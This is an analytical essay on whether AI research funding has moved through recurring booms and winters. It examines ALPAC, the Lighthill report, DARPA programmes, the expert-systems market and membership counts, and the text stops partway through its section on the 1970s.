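# Do booms and winters in AI research follow a recurring pattern, and would another civilisation repeat it?

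## What the question asks, and the usual story of AI's booms and winters

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to build machines that can do things that take intelligence when people do them, such as proving a theorem, following a conversation or recognising a face. The name dates from 1955, when John McCarthy used it to seek funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Most histories count that workshop, held in 1956, as the founding of the field. Since then, funding for AI and interest in it have risen and fallen, sometimes steeply. An AI boom is a period when funding, interest and expectations rise fast. An AI winter is a period of several years when funding and interest fall sharply across the field. In *Implications for AI Research*, the AI researcher Ted Senator gives the common version of the history, in which commercial hopes drove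 several booms over 75 years and the busts affected research funding as well as private investment.

Whether these swings form a pattern matters to anyone trying to guess how long the present boom will last. It also bears on how much of the history of technology is accidental. Would a civilisation with different wars, governments and companies also go through winters if it tried to build thinking machines?

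### The methods

Symbolic AI is built from hand-written rules and logic that operate on symbols. The programmer decides which objects and relations matter, gives each a symbol, and writes procedures that search combinations of these symbols for one that reaches a goal. A famous example is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis. It answered typed English questions about a simulated table of coloured blocks, using a separate subroutine that Winograd had written for each verb. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a 2024 column for Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh reports that Winograd later criticised the program, that he had carefully scripted its celebrated dialogue, and that it never worked reliably even on blocks.

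A neural network is a system of weighted connections that learns its weights from data, so nobody writes the rules. Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, *Between the Booms*, describes Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron of the late 1950s, which connected a crude 400-pixel camera to eight outputs through 512 adjustable weights. Training strengthened some weights and weakened others until the outputs fitted the examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with only one layer of weights can recognise a very limited range of patterns. Extra layers remove that limit but make it hard to tell which weights caused a mistake. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a solution called back-propagation, which passes the error at the output back through the layers to work out how far to shift each weight. "Deep learning" refers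 to neural networks with many layers.

An expert system is a symbolic AI program that applies rules taken from human specialists. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialists, drafted rules and ran them on test cases, then traced each wrong answer to the rules that produced it and asked the specialists for corrections. The best-known expert system was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed for the computer maker DEC. Its first release used 480 rules to turn a customer's order into a list of parts that would work together. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but Haigh notes that by 1989 the company had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

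### The chronology, and where it is soft

The usual story runs as follows.

| Period | Usual name | What the story puts there |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Founding | The Dartmouth workshop |
| 1956 to early 1970s | First boom | ARPA, the US defence research agency (later DARPA), pays for open-ended research, most of it symbolic |
| 1974 to 1980 | First winter | The British and US governments cut money for academic AI |
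| 1980 to 1987 | Expert-systems boom | Companies buy expert systems; Japan, the US and Britain start large state programmes |
| From 1987 | Second winter | The market for specialised AI computers collapses and DARPA turns to other kinds of computing; the end date is in dispute |
| From about 2012 | Present boom | Neural networks trained on large amounts of data |

The dates are less firm than they look in a table. Henry Kautz (2021), then director of the AI division of the US National Science Foundation, dated the first winter to 1967–1977 in his lecture *The Third AI Summer*, starting it seven years earlier than usual. Haigh denies that there was a winter in the 1970s. Whether there was one depends on what one counts.

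The second winter is well established, but historians disagree about when it ended. The entry *AI winter* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, dates its end to 1993. An archived encyclopedia entry from 2014, also called *AI winter*, describes expert systems as "slowly reaching the bottom" in 1993. Other accounts extend the winter to about 2000. Haigh calls it a two-decade slump and notes that no work in AI won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010.

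Much of this disagreement is about what it means for a winter to end. By Haigh's account, combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from a peak in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. The winter therefore ended in about 2000 if the end is when the decline stops, or a decade later if it is when attendance fully recovers. Neither definition is wrong, but a forecaster looking for the length of a winter will find six years in one source and more than twenty in another.

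### The 1984 panel

Accounts of the term "AI winter" trace it to a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Austin, Texas. The association's magazine later printed the transcript as McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), *The Dark Ages of AI*. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened the panel by describing "deep unease" among researchers old enough to remember the time before the boom, then sketched a worst case.

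He described a scenario set five years ahead. The US Strategic Computing Initiative, DARPA's new programme to put AI into military systems, has collapsed because its self-driving vehicles do not work. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a state effort to build a new kind of computer, has gone nowhere, and the Japanese government has left computing. Every start-up has failed, and large firms such as Texas Instruments have lost interest. After a backlash, nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He said this condition was "called the 'AI Winter' by some". The name alluded to nuclear winter, the global cooling that scientists of the time feared would follow a nuclear war. He did not think the scenario, or even a milder version of it, was likely.

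In the transcript, Drew McDermott introduces the phrase "AI winter" and attributes it to unnamed others. It is not known who coined it. Later accounts often credit other people. The *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, in its entry *AI Winter* (2021), credits Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank with naming the coming bust, and the archived entry of 2014 also credits them with the warning. The transcript does not support this. Minsky was not on the panel and is mentioned only because the science journalist Mitchell Waldrop had met him at a seminar that week. Schank was on the panel, but he spoke of "doomsday" and "dark ages", never of winter.

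The same encyclopedia entry repeats a causal chain from the writer Daniel Crevier, in which cynicism starts among researchers, spreads to the press and then reaches the funders. The 1984 panellists did not agree on this chain. Schank thought the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He feared that big companies, having staffed their AI groups with people who had read one book, would be disappointed, and that their presidents would complain to the top of the Defense Department. John McDermott, the designer of XCON, doubted the last step. He considered four ways customers might expect too much of AI and found none that would make them withdraw research money. He thought they would simply become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected a shake-out among the companies, but thought government funding would hold up or grow.

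Haigh judged that by the end of the decade the worst case was happening just as Drew McDermott had described it. The panel is therefore good evidence that insiders could imagine a bust in detail, but not that they could predict one, since McDermott and the official whose agency held much of the money both thought it improbable.

### Four things called "winter"

Drew McDermott's scenario combined several misfortunes, and the word "winter" is still used for more than one of them. It can mean a fall in funding, from government grants or private investment. It can also mean a fall in public attention, which one might measure by mentions in books and newspapers, or in research activity, meaning how many people work on AI, publish on it and study it. Some writers also use it for a stall in what AI systems can do, but a period in which systems stop improving, whatever happens to funding, is better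 called a capability plateau.

These have often not moved together in AI's history. The podcast network TWiT's summary of an interview with Haigh describes a funding "frost" in the 1970s at a few elite American laboratories, while membership and conference attendance grew in the wider field. Grants were harder to get in the 1990s, but Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established AI professors left in large numbers.

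AI systems kept improving through the second winter, after 1987, so a halt in technical progress does not explain it. In 1984 an IBM group's speech recogniser had a vocabulary of five thousand words and needed a mainframe running overnight to process each sentence. By the end of the 1990s an ordinary home computer could transcribe continuous speech well enough to be useful. Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, trained neural networks to read handwritten digits, and from 1996 commercial machines used its technology to read bank cheques.

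A fall in the use of terms like "AI" and "expert systems" may overstate the fall in the work itself, because some of that work went by other names. IBM, for example, did not think of its speech work as AI. Rule-based programs that companies had bought as expert systems in the 1980s came back in the 1990s as "business logic". The renaming had begun before the bust. At the 1984 panel, a man from a Fortune 50 company said his group was already trying to drop the term "AI", and was moving from "expert systems" to "knowledge systems", to keep expectations down.

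### Three claims about the pattern

Saying that AI moves in cycles could mean any of three things, each a stronger claim about causes than the one before.

The weakest is the regularity claim, that booms and winters come at regular intervals. Supporting it would require several winters with similar gaps between them. The usual chronology has only two, beginning in 1974 and 1987, and a single gap of thirteen years cannot show that gaps are regular. If that gap had repeated, a third winter would have begun in about 2000, just as conference attendance was starting to recover from its low in the second. The booms also differ in length. The first lasted about eighteen years, the second seven, and the current one has lasted fourteen so far. If Haigh is right about the 1970s, there has been only one winter, so there is no interval to measure.

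The sequence claim is that the same steps recur, though their timing varies: early results raise expectations, funding follows, the method falls short and the funders withdraw. Someone can accept this and still reject regularity. The claim would gain support if the funders' own papers gave disappointment with AI as the reason for each cut, and if the disappointment came before the cut. Cuts made for other reasons would count against it, as would disappointments that did the field no harm, which is what John McDermott expected. So would a country that worked on the same methods in the same years and had no winter. Haigh suggests South Korea, where AI publications and funding rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. This is only a hint of a counterexample, because the rise may show only that a small research community was catching up.

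The most ambitious claim, the universality claim, is that any civilisation that develops AI would pass through this sequence. For it to be true, the sequence claim must be true of our own history, and the causes must be of a kind that other histories would share. Nobody can observe another civilisation, so the evidence has to be indirect. Evidence that research communities with little contact with the United States met the same troubles in the same order would support the claim. Evidence that a winter depended on one law, one war or one official would weaken it.

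### Three kinds of cause

The universality claim therefore depends more on what caused the booms and winters than on when they happened. There are three candidate causes, and each had a spokesman in Austin in 1984.

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University gave an internal explanation, that the trouble lay in the research itself. He complained of a "very, very strong belief in omnipotence of simple architectures", the idea that if a small set of rules did something useful, 30,000 rules would do the rest. If the methods have such limits, people anywhere who try them on similar machines should run into the same limits.

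The general technological explanation is that AI has booms and busts because most high-technology fields do. A mathematician in the audience made this argument to the younger researchers, telling them that his own field could not train enough PhDs in the early 1960s and could not employ them all by the end of the decade. Kautz leans the same way when he compares AI's summers and winters with the hype cycle, the claim, associated with the consultancy Gartner, that expectations of a new technology peak, collapse and then recover to a steady level. If so, a civilisation whose investors and officials chased novelty as ours do would have winters in AI as it would in most technologies. But technologies do not all fare alike. Relational databases, which store data in linked tables, left the laboratory at about the same time as expert systems and by much the same route, through start-ups with university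 ties. Haigh points out that they became standard in business while the expert-systems market collapsed.

The external explanation looks to causes outside both the research and the pattern common to technologies in general, such as a war, a budget cut or a rival state's programme. Ohlander gave an example when asked about DARPA's speech-understanding research, which ran from 1970 to 1975 and then lost most of its support. The questioner assumed that people had seen the programme as a failure, but Ohlander blamed politics, saying that people sacrificed the speech work to pay for new things they wanted to do. He admitted that he had not been there and was repeating what others had told him. He also represented DARPA on the panel, which gave him some reason to be reassuring. The two accounts could both be true, since a programme with a poor reputation is easier to sacrifice. We would need to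 know what the funders wrote at the time to tell.

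## What the archives say about why funding was cut

Funders' surviving records can be used to test the sequence claim. Committees published their reasoning at length and some private letters survive, but there is little record of how much money each decision cut. Most of the figures show what a funder had spent before the cut.

### ALPAC and machine translation, 1966

In the usual story, the first funding cut was to machine translation, the attempt to make computers translate between human languages. American agencies wanted it for Russian scientific papers. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had funded research for about a decade when, in October 1963, the NSF's director asked the National Academy of Sciences for a committee to advise all three. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in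 April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Labs. It published its findings in *Language and Machines* (1966).

Doubts about the research began before the committee was formed. In *ALPAC*, John Hutchins (1996) points out that two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. Hutchins (2014) writes that the sponsors themselves had grown worried about the lack of progress by 1964.

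The committee judged that the government funded most of the research because it promised to save money or meet a need soon, rather than as science. It therefore studied the market for translation and found no shortage of translators. The US Employment Service had about 500 registered and no requests for a full-time one. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, which ran a machine system and paid people to correct the output, spent $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for contract translators. The government's Joint Publications Research Service produced better translations for $16 per 1,000 English words.

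The machine translations were also poor. Readers of uncorrected machine output in physics scored 29 percent lower on comprehension than readers of a human translation, and read 21 percent more slowly. Human correction narrowed those gaps to 13 and 11 percent. One system, translating a list of plants used in space experiments, printed "onion/bow" because the Russian word has both meanings and the program could not choose between them. Victor Yngve, who led the work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told the committee that machine translation served no useful purpose unless people corrected the output. In a 1964 paper he had described a "semantic barrier", arguing that a program would translate adequately only when it could understand the text.

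The committee also reprinted sentences from a 1954 demonstration and observed that they read better than the output of systems from ten years later. Hutchins thinks this comparison was unfair because the 1954 system could handle only a small set of sentences chosen for it, while the later systems had to handle unprepared text. Two of the four later systems were also still prototypes.

ALPAC's accounts list $19.8 million of government spending on machine translation: $11.9 million from the Department of Defense, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins estimates that US translation research received closer to $12–13 million, because ALPAC's total includes conferences, the committee's own costs, a British group, a large grant for work in Pennsylvania that was not directly about translation, and Air Force money that was probably spent on computer equipment. There is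 no comparable figure for the funding the agencies withdrew after 1966.

The dates of individual projects show that funders began to withdraw before the ALPAC report. Georgetown University, whose system the committee singled out for criticism, had received nothing since 1963. Government-backed projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962, and Harvard's in 1964. ALPAC's accounts show Air Force support falling from $2,045,000 in fiscal year 1964 to $680,000 in 1965, although the yearly totals had fluctuated before. But the NSF was still making grants of more than $200,000 in the spring of 1965. After the report, work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

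People who lived through the funding cuts disagreed about how complete they were. In *Machine Translation Resurrected*, Winfred Lehmann recalls that funding stopped abruptly and that the NSF paid no further attention to the subject until 1985. He led the Texas project, however, and concedes that some support continued. Rudolph Troike (1976), director of the Center for Applied Linguistics, called it a "widespread myth" that people had abandoned machine translation, and pointed to working systems at Oak Ridge and Wright-Patterson Air Force Base.

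The committee wanted research on computers and language to continue. A letter printed at the front of the report recommended that the NSF spend $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, which uses computers to study how language works. That is more than the three agencies had spent on machine translation in an average year. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the Academy's committee on science and public policy, explained that the statement was included because some people feared the report, read on its own, might end support for the whole subject. The news report in Science by Nelson (1967) opened by describing a victory for "plain untransistorized man" and said that the committee did not favour spending on further machine-translation research.

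ALPAC is the best case for the sequence claim in the record. An early demonstration raised hopes, money followed, the method ran into a problem that its own practitioners could identify, and a committee chosen by the funders cited this problem as a reason to stop. But the committee also gave a reason unrelated to the method, which was that good human translation was cheap and plentiful, so a somewhat better machine might have lost its funding too. The cut also fell only on machine translation, at a time when the main AI laboratories were doing very well.

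### ARPA changes its terms

Those laboratories depended on very few sponsors. IBM had supported AI in the 1950s and sent people to the Dartmouth workshop, but around 1960 an internal report strongly opposed broad support for AI, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). Government money, most of it military, filled the gap. Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that this left the field exposed because a handful of well-connected laboratories did most of the early work, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had produced nothing with clear commercial potential that might have attracted other sponsors.

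Early funding came with few conditions. In 1957 John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started MIT's AI project on a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded laboratory, who gave them a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine. In return they supervised some of his graduate students. From 1962 ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office funded research in a similarly loose way, on a far larger scale. Its first director, J.C.R. Licklider, supported groups he knew, without competitive review or requests for specific results. MIT's Project MAC, which developed ways for many users to share one computer, had about $2.3 million a year and spent roughly a third of it on AI, with few set objectives. Licklider later returned to MIT to run Project MAC.

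This began to change in 1969, when Lawrence Roberts took over the office. He gave AI a formal programme with its own budget lines, so somebody had to defend each line to the Defense Department, the administration and Congress. In the same period Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited military funding to research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Its supporters worried, during the Vietnam War, that the military had too much power over university science, and they had no particular complaint about AI.

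Historians disagree about the date of this law. The National Research Council gives 1969, while Haigh gives 1973 and connects it with ARPA's change of name to DARPA. The earlier date looks right because the Council quotes the wording of the test and describes Roberts and the directors who followed him working under it, though only the text of the act would settle the question. The date matters for Lighthill's reputation. A 1969 law would have been in force before anyone had asked him to look at AI, whereas a 1973 law would have coincided with the publication of his report, making their effects hard to separate.

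According to the Council, ARPA's AI money for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon "did not cease or even diminish much", but demands for interim reports and tangible results grew, and researchers felt constrained. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which had built a mobile robot called Shakey, did worse. Haigh mentions that ARPA's money for its robot project ended. The Council relied mainly on published accounts and interviews and looked at few of the funders' own records, so its statement about the other three laboratories is an informed judgement without a budget series to support it. Even so, the end of the informal grants changed the terms on which the elite laboratories worked more than it changed their income.

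### The speech programme

The lost money can be estimated for only one programme from these years, the speech-understanding research that Ron Ohlander defended at the 1984 panel. Roberts started it in 1971, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a computer that could follow 10,000 English words from any speaker. His advisers reduced the goal to 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a limited number of people in a quiet room. He committed $3 million a year for five years and planned a second five-year phase.

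At the end, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY system came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had fully worked out in advance how to test the systems, and an argument followed. Some researchers, including managers at DARPA, concluded that the programme had failed, and DARPA closed it without funding the second five years. At the same rate of funding, the follow-on would have received $15 million. Its loss is the nearest thing to a recorded cut anywhere in the 1970s.

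The National Research Council's history only partly supports Ohlander, who blamed politics, since it shows that officials did doubt the results. But they doubted the tests at least as much as the method. The method was working well, so a capability plateau was not what ended the programme. Two students at Carnegie Mellon, James and Janet Baker, had dropped the usual attempt to give the computer grammar and context. Their program, DRAGON, used statistics, such as how often certain words follow one another in English, and soon did better than its competitors. The Bakers later founded Dragon Systems, whose leading commercial dictation program of the 1990s descended directly from this work. IBM continued its speech research throughout, and DARPA returned to the field on a large scale in 1984.

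### The Lighthill report

The British episode is the most famous. The Science Research Council (SRC) distributed government money for science in British universities, and its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill for his view of AI. Lighthill was an eminent applied mathematician at Cambridge, known for his work on fluids. He had not worked in AI, and his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, describes how the subject appears to "a lay person after two months" of reading and discussion. He charged £12.60 a day for 39 days' work. The SRC published the survey in 1973 together with replies, including a hostile one by Donald Michie, who led a large AI group at the University of Edinburgh.

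Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines for factories. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B was the bridge between them, general work on machine intelligence that mainly involved building robots. He thought A and C were worthwhile despite some failures, and expected each to merge with the ordinary science or engineering closest to it. He thought B had failed and had no future as a subject.

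Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion" in the number of possible sequences of steps that symbolic programs of the time searched through. If ten steps are possible at each point, there are a million sequences of six steps and ten million of seven, so a computer ten times as fast can look only one step further ahead. A program that does well on a toy problem may therefore get nowhere on a real one, even on a much faster machine. Lighthill was right to worry, because once AI researchers had complexity theory, which measures how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, they found that many of their central problems belonged to classes for which nobody knows a method that avoids such growth.

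The historian Jon Agar went through Lighthill's papers at University College London and Michie's at the British Library for *What is science for?* (2020), and found that more than a scientific judgement internal to the field lay behind the report. Lighthill had held throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. He would have distrusted general research with no user waiting for it in any field, and research on machine intelligence was of that kind. Agar also found that the SRC gave Lighthill a "preliminary steer" on the direction of a report that looked independent. The Royal Society's article *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer" and adds that the SRC was worried about costs.

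Haigh goes further, writing that the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify ending funding for Michie's laboratory. He cites Agar's article but quotes no document that states this intent, and evidence of a steer does not show that the verdict was ordered in advance. A letter Lighthill wrote in November 1982, which Agar quotes, gives Haigh some support. In it, Lighthill claimed that the atmosphere created by his report had let the university keep its main AI work going "while Michie moved to the sidelines", which he regarded as a success. But Lighthill was defending himself ten years later, and he may have been pleased with a result that nobody planned.

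Edinburgh also had its own quarrels. The sociologist James Fleck, whom Agar also quotes, thought the group's concentration of talent, its publicity and its freedom from teaching had attracted hostility from departments with heavy teaching loads. Lighthill wrote in 1982 that difficulties there had driven out two of its leading scientists, Richard Gregory and Christopher Longuet-Higgins.

Sources also disagree about whether the SRC commissioned Lighthill's report. According to *Lighthill 17 years on*, a contribution to a journal debate about the report, it did not. The SRC's Computing Science Committee had produced an official policy review covering AI, published in June 1972, and Lighthill's paper was a private supplement that circulated informally in government before it appeared in print. This may be correct about the paper's official standing, but Lighthill's inquiry overlapped with the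 committee's. The letters that Agar cites start with one from Flowers to Lighthill in September 1971, and by February 1972 Lighthill was already collecting opinions and writing to Michie. It is unclear why Flowers, as chairman of the research council, wanted an outsider's view while his own committee was at work. Agar's "steer" is one possible explanation. Another, which Lighthill's own account implies, is that Flowers wanted an opinion from someone with no stake in the field.

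Michie had surveyed British computing for the SRC in the mid-1960s and drawn the field as a dumbbell, with advanced automation at one end, computer-based research on the nervous system at the other, and a bridge between them marked with a question mark. Lighthill's three categories are so similar that Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken them, directly or indirectly, from Michie. Agar finds this ironic because Lighthill's report damaged Michie's laboratory.

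None of these accounts gives the amount of money that British AI lost. Lighthill's letter suggests that the subject did not disappear at Edinburgh. In October 1982 a review by Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Needham had said in 1973 that he basically agreed with Lighthill's conclusions.

### Did Lighthill set off an international collapse?

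In the popular account, Lighthill's report ended British support for AI and then led funders elsewhere, especially in the United States, to ask harder questions and withdraw. If this is true, American funders should have cut their support after the report, and some should have cited it.

There is little support for the idea that Lighthill's report led to cuts in American funding. Roberts had put ARPA's AI work on a formal footing from 1969, and if the Mansfield Amendment also dates from 1969, both changes came before Lighthill wrote his report. ARPA's funding for its three main AI centres hardly fell, and the wider field kept growing through the decade. The transatlantic letters about the report listed in Agar's notes came from researchers. Nils Nilsson and ten colleagues from SRI, Stanford, MIT and the University of Southern California wrote in May 1973, and Charles Rosen of SRI wrote to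 Flowers in June. The notes list no letter in which an American official cited Lighthill as a reason to cut anything.

The National Research Council says that the Lighthill report gave "further impetus for change" in the United States, and this weaker claim could be true. An official who already had to justify AI spending to Congress might have found the report useful, or alarming. DARPA's correspondence from 1973 and 1974 would be the place to look for evidence of this. Haigh finds it unclear how, or even whether, an attack on one controversial laboratory caused a broad international collapse. On present evidence, it is better to treat that collapse as a legend and the report's effects as limited to Britain.

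### Expert systems as a business

The bust of the late 1980s differed from earlier ones because it involved private customers. Expert systems came out of work at Stanford, where Edward Feigenbaum's group began DENDRAL in 1965 to work out the structure of chemical compounds. DENDRAL took almost ten years to develop. The group's next important program, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections, and its designers kept the medical rules separate from the part of the program that reasoned with them. A vendor could therefore remove the medical rules and sell the rest, known as a shell, to a bank or an oil company, which would add its own rules.

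Peter Hart, who had worked on SRI's robot before co-founding an expert-systems firm, remembered new start-ups appearing at "what seemed like one a week". Feigenbaum co-founded three companies. He maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a skilled professional.

Customers, however, had bought an empty shell, and most of the expense lay in filling it and keeping the contents up to date. DEC, with XCON, is the best-documented case. It claimed that its systems saved $40 million a year, while the 59 staff who maintained them would have cost about $12 million, even at $200,000 each. But DEC was a giant computer manufacturer with a task that suited rules and thousands of orders to spread the cost over. A smaller firm could buy the product to replace scarce experts and then find that it had to hire specialists who were even harder to get. Haigh thinks most customers never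 built up the skills to use the software well, and notes that a shortage of AI specialists had driven up wages.

Expert systems also had a weakness McCarthy called brittleness. A small change in knowledge or working practice could make a program obsolete or too narrow to use. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had seen the problem in 1985, before the bust. Its study called expert systems the first real commercial products of 25 years of AI research, but also listed "several serious weaknesses" that would take fundamental breakthroughs to overcome.

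The downturn was still in the news in July 1990. *Comments on Martin Lam's article* cites a Wall Street Journal article from that month with a headline about slow growth and big cutbacks in the American AI industry. But many companies went on using expert systems after the excitement had gone. The National Research Council cites a 1997 estimate of more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems in use and a North American market of about $250 million a year. There is no matching figure for the peak, so we cannot say how far the market fell.

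Brittle rules are an internal cause. The crowd of start-ups, the rising wages and the companies that set up AI groups without the staff to run them could come with any fashionable product, so they belong to the general technological pattern.

### The Lisp machines

The firms that made special computers for AI had a separate problem. Most American AI researchers wrote their programs in Lisp, a language McCarthy had devised in the 1950s. Lisp managed memory automatically and handled symbols well, but it ran slowly on ordinary machines, so two companies that came out of MIT sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run it efficiently. This market collapsed in the late 1980s. The usual explanation is that ordinary workstations and personal computers had become fast enough to run the same software for much less money.

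Haigh mentions the machines but gives no sales figures, so the explanation rests on indirect evidence, some of it from software. According to the National Research Council, by 1992 customers could choose among 29 expert-system shells for IBM-type personal computers and 11 for the Apple Macintosh, so they no longer had to buy an exotic computer to run an expert system.

If this is right, the most dramatic business failure of the second winter is weak evidence about whether AI worked. A maker of specialised computers has to recover the cost of each new design from a small group of customers, while makers of general-purpose computers can spread it over millions. Specialised hardware can fail for this reason in any branch of computing, so a civilisation with a mass market for ordinary computers might well repeat the failure.

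### Japan and Strategic Computing

Governments had helped to inflate the boom. Japan's Fifth Generation project promised computers that people could talk to in ordinary language, and Feigenbaum campaigned very successfully to present it as a threat to the American economy. He warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles, without massive public investment in expert systems. He wanted something like "a kind of space shuttle program" for knowledge systems. Britain responded to the new mood with its Alvey programme and the European Community with ESPRIT. In this account, Japan was an external cause of the boom, much as the Soviet Union had been in the 1950s. Explaining why the Japanese project itself fell short of its promises would require Japanese records rather than American or British ones.

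The main American response was DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, begun in 1983. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who wrote its history, put its cost at $1 billion over ten years. By 1985 it had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions. The plan was to develop everything from chips and parallel computers to vision, speech and expert systems at the same time, and then combine the results in military machines. It assumed that existing AI methods were ready for large-scale use and only needed faster hardware.

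DARPA justified the programme to Congress by its direct military applications, with a self-driving land vehicle as a test case. This may have been a delayed effect of the Vietnam-era legislation. An office that could once support a laboratory on trust now had to promise particular machines, whose failures were easy to see. I would not press the point, since DARPA would have had to make promises for a billion-dollar programme under any law.

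DARPA gave up the vehicle at the end of 1987. By then, speech recognition had progressed well, but other projects had disappointed, and people inside the programme complained that its parts did not fit together. Budget cuts under President Reagan had also reduced its funding. Jack Schwartz, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought the agency should "surf", catching technologies as they rose, and he did not believe AI was the next wave. The historian Pamela McCorduck describes his cuts to AI as deep and brutal. Roland and Shiman conclude that DARPA's leaders swept Strategic Computing "under the carpet" and redirected computer research to high-performance computing, meaning very fast numerical machines for problems such as scientific simulation.

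It is unclear how much money Schwartz took from AI. The $1 billion covers the whole initiative up to 1993, including hardware, so it doesn't show how much AI received or lost. It does show that the government kept funding advanced computing. Much of what AI researchers experienced as a winter was the same agency shifting its support to other areas of computing.

Disappointment with the vehicle did come before the cut, as the sequence claim requires. But a different head of the office might have kept the speech work and the driving research and dropped the rest. Driving research at Carnegie Mellon's Navlab, which DARPA had also funded, laid foundations for later self-driving vehicles. DART, a scheduling program that came out of the initiative, helped the American military plan transport for the 1991 Gulf War.

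### What archives cannot show

Archives record some people much better than others. ARPA's handshake contracts went to a few institutions, and the keynote speeches and memoirs later came from people who had worked or trained there. Haigh suspects that their experience has shaped how people remember the whole field's history. Researchers at provincial universities who never had ARPA money left no complaints about losing it. Accounts of the Lighthill affair rely largely on the papers of its two main antagonists.

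A stated reason may also be a pretext. ALPAC and Lighthill both published technical arguments that were largely sound. We know that the SRC steered the Lighthill report only because Agar read the letters as well as the report. Nobody seems to have done the same for ALPAC's sponsors, whose private reasons might have been just as mixed.

The hardest limit to overcome is that no archive can show whether ARPA would have tightened its terms without the Vietnam War, or whether Edinburgh would have kept its money if Michie had been easier to work with. Britain and the United States offer a crude comparison. Within a few years of each other, and for different local reasons, both began to demand that AI research show practical results. The common factor may have been a change in how governments thought about science in general, rather than a reaction to AI research itself, because the Mansfield Amendment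 applied to all military research and Lighthill held his views about all of science.

ALPAC fits the sequence claim well, and the expert-systems market fits it fairly well, with customers in place of government funders. Strategic Computing fits in part. The Lisp machines fit badly because the failure was in the hardware business, and the Mansfield Amendment does not fit because Congress was not disappointed with AI. The table sorts the causes of each cut. The grades are judgements from the evidence above, and "none found" means only that these records show no such cause.

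| Episode | Money on record | Internal cause | General technological cause | External cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1966 | About $20 million spent beforehand, or $12–13 million by Hutchins's count; sum cut unknown | Strong: programs could not resolve meaning | Weak: a small demonstration raised hopes too far | Moderate: human translators were cheap and plentiful |
| ARPA's new terms, from 1969 | Little reduction at the three main centres | Weak | None found | Strong: a Vietnam-era law and closer budget scrutiny |
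| Lighthill report, 1973 | Sum cut unknown | Moderate: the combinatorial explosion | None found | Strong: the SRC's steer, worries about cost, quarrels at Edinburgh |
| Speech programme, mid-1970s | $15 million spent; a five-year follow-on lost | Disputed: officials disagreed about the test results | None found | Possible: newer projects wanted the money |
| Expert-systems market, late 1980s | Peak and fall unknown; about $250 million a year in a 1997 estimate | Strong: brittle rules that needed constant upkeep | Strong: a rush of start-ups and unprepared buyers | Weak in the bust; fear of Japan had fed the boom |
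| Lisp machines, late 1980s | Unknown | Weak | Strong: cheaper general-purpose computers caught up | None found |
| Strategic Computing, from 1987 | $1 billion in all, 1983 to 1993; AI's loss unknown | Moderate: the vehicle and other projects disappointed | Weak: the agency moved to a newer favourite | Strong: budget cuts and a new director |

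## Whether counts of people, papers and mentions show cycles

Funders recorded many reasons for cutting AI but few figures for how much they cut. Another way to look for winters is to count things that should shrink when a field is in trouble, such as society membership, conference attendance, published papers and mentions in books. These counts include people at universities that never had an ARPA contract, whom the memoirs mostly leave out. Their main drawback is that many of them depend on the term "artificial intelligence", which researchers have adopted and dropped as fashions changed.

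### The 1970s

Thomas Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), that there was no first AI winter. He bases this on two counts, one of which is the membership of SIGART, a special interest group that AI enthusiasts in the ACM formed in 1966. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, when the Lighthill report came out, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, after five years that are usually described as the worst of the first winter. Membership grew by about 19 percent a year in the four years before the report and about 23 percent a year in the five years after it.

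The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978, by which time one member in eleven belonged to SIGART. This comparison may slightly overstate AI's relative growth, because computing was growing faster than the ACM. American universities awarded 15,121 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1980–81, up from 2,388 a decade earlier, according to Haigh's later column. Some of SIGART's growth may simply be AI's share of the newcomers to computing, but a field that keeps its share of so many newcomers is not in a winter.

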